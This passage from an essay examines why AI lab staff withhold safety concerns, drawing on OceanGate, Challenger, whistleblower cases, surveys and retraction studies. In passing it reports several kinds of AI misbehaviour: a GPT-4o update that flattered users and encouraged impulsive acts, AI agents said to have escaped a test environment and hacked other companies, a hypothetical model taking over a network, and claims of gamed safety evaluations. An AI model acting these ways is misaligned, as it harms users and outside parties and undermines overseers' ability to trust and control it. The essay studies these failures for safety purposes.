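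Boldness is also hard to separate from OceanGate's other problems. Staff feared dismissal, managers belittled those who objected, and the company was so short of money that in 2023 it asked employees to go without pay for a while. Rush was chief executive, chief pilot and, in practice, safety officer. Even if nobody had admired boldness, employees would have had good reason to keep quiet. The high turnover suggests many did not admire Rush, in which case he held his position more through ownership and intimidation than prestige. The director who talked about an explorer mindset may simply have wanted to get rid of someone inconvenient.

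Warnings had little trouble reaching Rush in such a small company, since he heard many of the objections himself. Aerossurance suggests that employees at a larger, more conventional organization would probably have resisted him in a more organized way. A frontier lab has more people who could resist, but more layers in which a warning could get lost. Rush was willing to dive in Titan himself, which suggests that he believed what he said. A promise not to punish critics might have protected Lochridge's job without changing Rush's mind about the hull.

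### From past disasters to AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are open to the same drift. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and identify four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the gradual loss of independent oversight. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, and were unprepared when several occurred together. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and managers at the regulator overruled engineers who raised concerns.

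All four causes are present in frontier labs, according to Barkett and colleagues. The labs are racing one another, and each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Safety researchers and executives work with different information and incentives. Labs also write, carry out and enforce most of the policies meant to restrain them. A company could therefore complete every step of its safety process and still drift toward disaster. Barkett and colleagues think the danger may be greater than at NASA, because the labs are young and their systems are harder to understand.

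If this is right, it partly undercuts the prestige hypothesis. None of the four causes requires anyone to admire boldness, and a team of cautious people could drift the same way under enough pressure. A lab that changed whom it admired but kept the same launch schedule and reporting lines might gain very little. Prestige could still make the drift worse if lucky releases gave a leader like Tomas more influence over the next decision.

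Barkett and colleagues also write that in all three disasters people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled through the proper processes. This describes Challenger and Boeing well, but Three Mile Island less well, because by the researchers' own account the operators often did not report faults, and important information never reached the people who could have acted on it. The cases seem to involve different mixtures of silence, lost messages and rejected warnings, and each calls for a different remedy.

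Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of AI labs with NASA and Boeing is weak. Safety researchers have left AI labs, and labs have rewritten their safety policies, but both could happen in a company that was learning as well as in one that was drifting. They propose a way to distinguish the two. A lab that is learning should change its policies when new safety information appears, while a drifting lab's changes should follow its competitors' moves and become more permissive over time. They also concede that AI labs are far more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. They believe awareness is not enough, but admit that this is hard to verify.

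A deeper problem is that people usually study these organizations because of a disaster. Mistake Bank (2011) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen in which several near misses preceded every disaster they examined, and people had ignored or misread most of them. How well ignored near misses predict disaster also depends on how often people ignore them and no disaster follows. If ten of 1,000 projects ended in disaster, all after ignored near misses, and half of the other 990 also ignored near misses, only about 2% of the projects that ignored them would have ended in disaster. An investigator who studied only the ten disasters would find ignored near misses every time and might greatly overestimate the danger.

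Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases for their unusually good records, and that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Such cases also leave out launches that someone stopped in time, which rarely lead to a public inquiry. The study of NASA's anomalies is better in this respect because it drew on two decades of missions rather than a few famous accidents.

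A lab could collect similar evidence by recording every concern on the day someone raises it, along with how serious that person thinks it is and what each manager does next. Researchers could then compare the warnings that managers accepted with those they rejected, before anyone knew how the releases turned out. They would still need to investigate the rejected warnings that were not followed by harm, because some would have been false alarms and others near misses.

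## What is known about safety warnings inside AI labs

No frontier lab appears to have published a record like this, so outsiders rely on weaker evidence. Academics have interviewed people who build AI, but mostly outside the frontier labs. Lab employees have described their own experiences, often anonymously or after leaving, and OpenAI has published an account of a launch it regretted. In July 2026 more than 1,300 lab employees, some of them very senior, publicly warned about the pace of AI development, which is evidence against the idea that labs silence worried people.

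### Interviews with people who build AI

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what makes people feel free to criticize AI projects in front of their teams. They recruited 16 people from four teams that had discussed AI ethics before. Two teams worked at an American technology company, one worked at a European streaming company, and one was a group of activists. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game in which players imagine what could go wrong with a product such as a food delivery robot. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players and asked how the game compared with discussions at work.

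Some found it hard to object when their colleagues were enthusiastic. One woman at the streaming company said that when someone presented new technology at a large meeting, the chat filled with praise and thumbs-up emojis, which made it difficult to speak out. A woman at the other company had heard that she was "too negative at work". She was trying to be a team player and to save her disagreements for what she felt most strongly about.

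This is closer to the boldness hypothesis than the "troublemaker" label that office workers feared is, because her colleagues seem to have treated doubt as a lack of enthusiasm. But people can be enthusiastic about a technology without admiring those who make large bets on it, and the complaint was that she was negative, not timid.

Status also mattered in more ordinary ways. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed to be wrong, she would wonder whether the mistake was hers. Another participant had noticed that people tended to agree with senior professors. A very senior participant joked about being willing to talk about anything, but added that this might not have been true at a younger age. The woman thought the engineer probably knew better and was not necessarily afraid of him, so a promise of protection would not have changed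 her mind.

People also held back concerns that seemed outside what their team could act on. Some engineers dismissed problems as edge cases that would never happen, and time pressure pushed teams toward problems with a technical fix. When someone raised the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied that they had been told to use the models. Deadlines and futility explain these cases better than status does. However, one participant said that a big enough ethical problem became a "product question". Teams might therefore consider a warning about a dangerous capability but not one about the climate.

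A manager's presence did not always silence people. One team played the game with its manager, and its other members said they felt free to speak. They had worked on an ethics team, where criticism was part of the job. On another team, a man mentioned during the game that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his colleagues this, although they often discussed safety with him. He may have been afraid to, or the subject may never have come up.

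Widder and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. Many teams they approached were reluctant to give them access because the work was sensitive, so the study may have missed the places where criticism is hardest. Participants also talked mainly about issues such as fairness, privacy and jobs. Colleagues can dismiss these as differences of opinion more easily than they can dismiss two simulated break-ins.

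The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said the engineers worked in organizations "where raising concerns costs you professionally".

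The study identifies box-ticking compliance, commercial pressure, deadlines and rewards for speed over rigor as obstacles. Those rewards could include prestige for boldness, but they could equally be bonuses. An engineer who has told her boss about a problem and still can't fix it lacks influence, but she isn't silent. The university's announcement doesn't say how many interviews were done or how often engineers mentioned each obstacle, so readers can't tell from it which mattered most.

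Neither study was designed to sample frontier labs, where employees may have much more money at stake and a launch may attract worldwide attention.

### What lab employees have told outsiders

Most of the evidence from inside frontier labs is testimony. For a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of what they said in private. One thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another doubted their lab could contain the kind of AI it expected to build. A person with direct knowledge of one lab believed the lab was gaming its safety evaluations.

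Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people were wondering whether to go public. They expected that if they did, they would probably lose their influence over later decisions. Influence is part of status, so this supports the claim that people expect to lose status by disclosing risks. But they expected to lose influence for taking a dispute outside the company, which even a very cautious employer might resent.

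They may also have stayed quiet to do more good later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who goes public has a 10% chance of stopping one bad release. If she keeps her job, she has a 5% chance of stopping each of the next five, or about a 23% chance of stopping at least one, so silence looks like the better choice. But she can make the same argument before every release, and so never go public.

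Gladstone's excerpts show that some lab employees would voice worries in confidence that they would not raise in public. But Gladstone wanted stronger government action and chose which remarks to share, so the excerpts can't show how common these worries were.

Law and money were the main obstacles to speaking out for the people who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the signers as 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that they also considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient. Those protections cover people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal. One signer, Daniel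 Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although the company later backed down.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind in London were still frustrated in November 2026 by legally binding limits on what they could say publicly. Like the confidentiality agreements, these limits can't explain silence within a team.

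Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say in what was appropriate to publish. A company could restrict publication to protect its image even if its researchers greatly respected careful critics.

When Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, left the company in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by The Next Web. His remark bears on what people at the lab valued, but he was writing about the company's priorities rather than about which colleagues had the most respect, and products bring in revenue as well as admiration.

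Other insiders have spoken to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. One expected that using official reporting channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how their company's procedures worked. The first insider's fear resembles the airline first officers' worry about damaging a relationship. The consequences this insider expected could include a loss of respect, but also duller projects or a smaller bonus.

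Lab employees can also lose their jobs. In fall 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch and other advocates for AI whistleblowers. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns.

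The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Either way, their colleagues may have learned what OceanGate's staff learned from Lochridge's dismissal, that raising safety concerns can get someone fired. If researchers at OpenAI now say less, fear for their jobs would be enough to explain it.

### A model that "felt" slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the best evidence of what happens when someone in a lab expresses a doubt. It is the company's account of a failed update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later.

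Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff try the new version and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, then launched it because users had responded well. It now calls that the wrong decision.

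The testers voiced their doubts and the people deciding on the launch knew about them, so the warnings were discounted rather than withheld. An example with invented numbers shows how sensible people could have made this mistake. If one update in ten is bad, and testers sense something wrong with 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, then an update they complain about has about a 31% chance of being bad.

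Suppose managers also believe that trial users like 90% of good updates but only 20% of bad ones. If users like the update, the chance that it is bad falls to about 9%, and launching seems reasonable. But people often enjoy flattery. If users like 90% of sycophantic updates too, their approval doesn't help managers tell whether the update is sycophantic, and the chance should stay at 31%. The managers' mistake would then be relying on user approval to detect sycophancy when it could not.

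According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, it can be very hard to say what is wrong with a model, and relying on qualitative judgment "feels risky". To decide whether OpenAI was careless, we would need to know how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The company had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it had little experience to draw on.

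Admiration for boldness may still have played a part. The testers might have expressed stronger doubts on a team that respected doubters more, or someone may have softened their comments before passing them to decision-makers. OpenAI summarizes the comments without quoting them, so it is impossible to tell. A company may also find it less embarrassing to blame its measurements than its culture. Still, OpenAI's account is more credible than most corporate explanations, because OpenAI admits that its staff had doubts and that it went ahead anyway.

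Money and competition could also have made managers reluctant to wait, but the account contains no direct evidence that either did. OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good. That promise will help most if testers are willing to say "Don't launch this", which takes more courage than saying that a model feels odd.

### Warnings from senior people

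On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 signers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among them Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

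If lab employees generally lost respect by worrying about AI, it would be surprising for so many of them and their bosses to have signed such a list. A recent scare had probably made signing easier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that a week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

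In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long social media post. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two senior colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

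Coxon's case is weak evidence about the risks of speaking up and staying, because he had already decided to leave. Hubinger and Marks are better evidence, since they criticized the industry while still working in it. But Anthropic employs both to work on safety, so their colleagues presumably expect them to worry. A researcher on a product team might take a greater risk by writing the same thing.

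Marks's remark about seniority has several possible explanations. Senior employees may know more about the dangers, or they may feel freer to speak, like the veteran in the study by Widder and colleagues. Anthropic may also tend to promote people who worry, which would mean that concern brings status there. The remark is hard to reconcile with Mills's reporting, in which employees at frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Senior researchers and executives may hold different views, or executives may worry about AI in ten years while their staff worry about the model they are testing now.

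Warning about AI may have become prestigious in some labs. If newcomers copy the people they most admire, as Henrich and Gil-White argued, they will notice when a chief scientist signs a warning. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development the most important thing the company had published in a while. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so an employee there may gain respect by taking the danger seriously.

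A warning can also be bold. Someone who announces that her company's technology could end humanity is making a dramatic claim about its power. A team that admires confidence might like her for it and be much less impressed by a colleague who thinks a test could be faulty.

None of this proves that the signers gained anything. Nobody seems to have compared colleagues' opinions of signers and non-signers, and many signers probably signed because they were frightened. Any prestige may also be confined to a few companies. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organizations. When asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 5% named hype. Fewer than 8% of the people invited took part, and opinions may have changed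 a great deal since 2024. But the results suggest that a researcher who never mentions extinction may just be more worried about something else.

### Signing a letter and delaying a launch

Even if general warnings bring prestige, Ines may get none for telling Tomas that the model isn't ready. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive, and signing did not require her team to miss a deadline.

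The signers also argued that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. This is a good reason to ask for government help, but Tomas could use it against Ines. He could argue that a delay would only let a rival get ahead, call her request naive, and still consider himself concerned about safety.

General warnings are safer for the speaker because nobody can quickly prove them wrong. A person who warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade loses little credibility if none occurs in the next year. But Ines's colleagues could find out in three days whether someone had left a password in a file. If they found one, she would have delayed a release over a mistake in the test.

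In the model of speaking and silence, signing could be worthwhile even if it had no chance of changing anything. Suppose p is 0, q is 0.9, and the possible gain and loss in status are both 1. The total is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so the employee signs. Ines's warning to Tomas came to −3. The same person could sensibly sign but avoid giving a warning like Ines's, so her signature would be weak evidence of whether she reports problems at work.

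Widder and colleagues found a similar contrast on a small scale. Players talked freely about imaginary products, but one participant said that in earlier ethics training, people became defensive once the conversation turned to their own projects and stopped exploring everything that could go wrong.

The statement might still help Ines a little, because knowing that many people in the industry are worried makes her less likely to think she is the only one. If Tomas signed it, she could remind him of that. But colleagues who had all signed could still misread one another's silence about the two runs.

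Some evidence suggests that lab employees argue about particular models. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to release their most powerful models, or train new ones at all. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. These debates suggest that at least some employees are willing to object. But her sources were anonymous, and it is impossible to tell from her reporting how many people had similar doubts and said nothing.

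Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger legal protection, write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the two events were unrelated and gave another reason for firing her, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. For the same reason, this case is not proof of retaliation.

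### Surveys of silence

One survey gives figures for silence among AI workers, but they are weak evidence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of respondents said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

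Reputation and money appear to matter about equally in these answers, though people can fear being blacklisted without caring what their teammates think of them. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked at a frontier lab. The 82%, like the 85% in the interviews by Milliken and her colleagues, counts anyone who has *ever* kept quiet.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a more relevant survey. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers the barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Some questions cover details that only insiders are likely to know, so that the researchers can spot impostors. AIWI was still recruiting in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results by early December.

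The results could be biased because employees choose whether to take part. If 40% of lab employees have withheld a concern, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, then 57% of respondents will have withheld one. AIWI lets people leave out their employer's name and says it won't compare companies. This protects respondents, but it will make it hard to learn whether employees withhold concerns more often where people admire boldness.

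Surveys can also make a workplace look better than it is. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) describes a consulting firm where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. Employees gave a favorable rating and later raised a substantial concern in 20% to 41% of 44 interviews, depending on what counted as favorable. Consultants are not machine learning researchers, but a lab should probably be cautious if nearly all its staff say in a survey that they feel free to speak.

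The "prestige tax" survey is for junior and mid-level staff at AI safety and evaluation organizations, such as METR and Apollo, rather than at the frontier labs. James-Hartree wants to know what they withhold, why, and how much it matters. The request for participants went out in April 2026 and still included no results in September. The survey concerns the prestige of senior people, not prestige for boldness. A junior researcher may be afraid of looking naive in front of someone whose papers she studied at university, even if that person is famous for being careful.

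No published study seems to directly measure how much machine learning teams respect boldness, or test whether that respect reduces the reporting of risks. Researchers could ask members of many teams which colleagues they most respect, and ask other people to rate how boldly those colleagues make claims. They could then compare how many planted problems each team's members report. With 20 teams, only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would stand out clearly from chance, so the study would probably need teams from several competing labs.

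## Who reports a flawed experiment, and what it costs them

Reporting a real flaw in an experiment can embarrass the person who made the mistake, whereas reporting a planted problem embarrasses nobody. Often the person who made the mistake is also the one best placed to notice it. Psychologists and economists have studied what happens to scientists who turn out to be wrong, and the damage to them seems to depend a great deal on who reports the mistake and how senior they are.

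### How experiments go wrong without anyone lying

Leakage occurs when researchers test a model on material it saw in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems and 95% of those it saw in training. If a fifth of the test problems leaked into the training data, it will score 67%, and researchers can't tell from the score alone that leakage added seven points.

Weak baselines are also common. A baseline is the older method that researchers compare a new one with. Both have settings that people must tune by trial and error, and a team may spend months on its own method but only an afternoon on the old one. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to new neural network designs but that really came from better tuning. A design that had hardly changed since 1997 did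 best once researchers tuned all the designs equally well. Lipton and Steinhardt also complained that authors often made several changes at once without testing which of them had helped.

Selective reporting can produce a gain from nothing at all. Imagine a new method that is exactly as good as the baseline. Both average 70 points on a benchmark, and luck typically moves a run up or down by about one point. The team runs the baseline once, runs its own method 20 times with slightly different settings, and publishes the best result. Since all 21 runs are equally likely to come out on top, the chance that the winner is one of the team's 20 is

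20 / 21 ≈ 95%

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 runs will average about 71.9, so a worthless method will seem to gain nearly two points. If the team had averaged 20 runs of each method, the two averages would usually have been within about 0.6 points of each other.

This team can miss a flaw in an experiment without anyone being dishonest, because researchers look for a bug when a run disappoints but tend to stop looking once one goes well. The same habit can make a model look safe. The model that Ines tested took over the network in two of 20 runs, so a lab that ran the test only once would have had a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

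The test itself may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One automatic test accepted only solutions containing a function with a particular name, which did not appear in the problem description.

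That makes about 82 faulty problems in the whole set, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models already scored 80.9%. But the problems had also leaked. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The faulty problems lowered scores and the leak raised them, and nobody could tell from a total score how much each had contributed. OpenAI tracks programming ability partly because it considers very capable autonomous programming a possible danger, so a test that rejects correct answers could make a model look safer than it is.

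Simpler mistakes are very common. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published machine learning papers for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. At NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The researchers checked 316 flagged errors by hand and found that 83% were real. In a separate test, GPT-5 caught only 60% of the errors they had planted in their own papers. Allowing for both false alarms and missed errors, the true average may be closer to 6.5. Most errors were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might change how a reader understood the results.

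Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore questions of experimental design, so their count leaves out most weak baselines and unreported runs. Still, the count suggests that an author who admits a mistake is admitting to something nearly everyone has done.

### Who knows about the flaw

Anyone with the test files could discover that a programming test demands an unmentioned function name, but only the team can count the runs it left out of a paper. Outsiders also seem to rarely check AI safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers in the field and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length, but an author loses much less by writing that a method may not work everywhere than by writing that last year's result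 was wrong. Navaie judged the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%.

In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 researchers, many of them psychologists, and found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. Those researchers described the case for which they felt most responsible. About half blamed questionable practices such as selective reporting. The loss of confidence had become public in only 17% of cases.

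Those who had not gone public cited uncertainty more often than fear for their reputation. Of this group, 68% did not feel sure enough, 46% thought it unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and 33% worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings. Another reason, given by 24%, was worry about how others would see it, and about as many couldn't think of a suitable place to publish a correction. People may find it easier to admit to uncertainty than to fear, and the sample was not representative. But these answers resemble the common belief among office workers that they need solid data before speaking to a boss. Three days and some computing time to check the result would help an unsure researcher more than a promise of protection.

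Rohrer and colleagues also invited psychologists to publish statements about findings they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes. Comments on social media were overwhelmingly positive, but the project received statements about only 13 studies. Of the people surveyed, 38 (about 12%) had a finding that met the project's conditions. Many researchers may never have heard of the invitation. Even so, researchers seem much more willing to praise people who correct themselves than to do the same.

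One of the 13 statements shows how hard it is for researchers to recognize selective reporting in their own work. Richard Lucas and a coauthor excluded some participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. Lucas still finds the reason convincing, but admits that he and his coauthor would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they had hoped.

### What a retraction costs

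Journals retract papers found to be seriously wrong, whether through fraud or honest error. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) measured how a retraction affected citations to the authors' earlier, unretracted papers. They compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had gathered citations at the same pace until the retraction. If someone other than the authors had reported the problem, the earlier papers received 6.9% fewer citations a year than expected, and the gap grew to 12.5% after five years. If the authors had reported it themselves, there was no statistically significant loss.

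Authors who report their own errors have probably made more innocent ones than authors whom somebody else catches, so it is hard to conclude that honesty itself helps them. Only 22% of the retractions were self-reported, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these may have involved mistakes that were easier to explain.

The comparison also leaves out authors who say nothing and get away with it. On average a retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year, whoever reported the problem. When it was someone else, an author's earlier papers together lost another 2.36. An author who owns up therefore loses about 2.88 citations a year, while one who stays silent loses about 5.24 if caught and nothing if not. If d is the chance of getting caught, silence is the worse choice only when

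5.24d > 2.88, or d > 55%

With the larger losses that appear after five years, the threshold falls to about 35%. This calculation is crude because it counts only citations and assumes that the retractions caused the losses. It still shows why authors may not report a flaw even when honesty carries no penalty. Most would presumably put their chance of getting caught far below 35% if the flaw lay in runs their team never reported.

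A private warning can change that choice. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, who contributed another of the 13 statements, had published their data and analysis code. A colleague who wanted to use the data and code in a workshop told them the analysis looked wrong. Within a couple of days they agreed that the main result no longer held, and they asked the journal themselves to retract the paper.

A retraction can also harm some members of a team more than others. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) studied retracted papers with several authors, where none of the authors had reported the problem and it was unclear who was to blame. Eminent authors lost few or no citations to their earlier work. Less established authors lost a substantial number, and more when they had an eminent coauthor. Readers who can't tell who made a mistake seem to blame the person they know least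 about. But Jin and colleagues cite research by Azoulay and colleagues (2017) in which eminent scientists suffered especially heavy losses after fraud or misconduct, when it is usually obvious who was responsible.

If Ines and Tomas published a flawed evaluation together and a stranger exposed the flaw, Ines would probably lose more, so she has a good reason to raise it early. Tomas has the power to correct the paper but has less to lose by leaving it alone.

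Lipton and Steinhardt seem to have expected something similar in machine learning. They took their examples of bad practice mainly from well-known researchers, and from their own papers, because criticism might harm junior authors who could not easily respond.

After a retraction, beginners can lose their research careers as well as citations. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) followed thousands of scientists who had papers retracted. Of those who eventually stopped publishing, about 46% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Researchers who had published their first paper within the previous three years were much more likely to leave than more experienced researchers. Many young scientists leave research anyway, but scientists with a retraction also left earlier than similar scientists without one, and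 the gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention.

Only about a quarter of those retractions were due to mistakes, and authors were less likely to leave science after a mistake than after misconduct or plagiarism. The overall figures therefore overstate the risk of leaving for someone who made an honest error. Memon and colleagues also found that authors who stayed kept and gained more collaborators than similar authors without a retraction, though the coauthors they kept tended to be less senior and less productive.

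These studies apply only loosely to a frontier lab. Most of the retractions were in fields such as biology and medicine. Machine learning researchers often post their papers online and can replace them with corrected versions, which attracts less notice than a retraction. An internal safety test isn't cited, so it can't lose citations when someone reports a flaw in it. It is probably still true that people judge an error partly by who reports it, and that junior people can suffer for mistakes they share with senior ones.

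### Feared damage and actual damage

*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) examined whether scientists fear admitting error more than they need to. The researchers asked 281 published scientists, mostly in psychology, to imagine that another laboratory had tried twice to repeat a well-known finding and failed. Some imagined this about a finding of their own that they were proud of, and others about a stranger's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either wrote online that the finding looked wrong or insisted that it was real.

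Participants who imagined their own finding predicted what other scientists would think of them. The rest said what they themselves would think of the stranger. The table shows the average damage on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers are worse.

| | Own finding, admits error | Own finding, insists | Stranger's finding, admits error | Stranger's finding, insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the finding | 2.74 | 3.01 | 2.04 | 2.55 |
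| Suspicion of other work | 3.04 | 2.86 | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| Scientific reputation | 2.63 | 2.83 | 2.03 | 2.33 |
| Social reputation | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.34 |
| Overall | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.38 |

People expected an error to damage their own reputation more than it would have lowered their opinion of a stranger, by about 0.6 points overall. They thought more of a stranger who admitted the error than of one who insisted they were right, but they did not expect admitting it to make much difference to their own reputation.

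Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. But their study records what people say they would think of someone, which may differ from what they do think. Participants may have judged other scientists' harshness correctly and overestimated their own generosity. Many also came to the study through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been unusually active. And because another laboratory had already published the failure, the experiment compares admitting an error with denying it. Ines, like most people who find a flaw first, could also say nothing.

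Other research is divided. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites a survey of Americans as a sign that researchers may be right to worry about failed replications. In the experiments reported in *No harm in being self-corrective*, members of the public did not trust scientists less for criticizing their own findings, but did trust them less for presenting those findings as final. Neither result is strong evidence of what a team leader thinks of a junior colleague.

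A lab's best response depends on whether the fear is accurate. If a researcher overestimates what she would lose, as Ines might because of last spring's jokes, her lab could change her mind just by showing her how colleagues treated the last few people who admitted a mistake. If her fear is accurate, reassuring her would be misleading, and it would stop working as soon as someone saw a colleague suffer for being honest. The lab would have to reduce the harm to people who report mistakes, for example by making sure that a junior author doesn't take the blame for a joint error.

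Fetterman and Sassenberg's results favor telling researchers how much reporting a flawed experiment is actually likely to harm them. An established researcher may be much safer than she thinks, but the studies of junior authors suggest that some beginners are right to worry, so a lab that gave both the same reassurance could mislead the beginner.

### How AI companies have handled their errors

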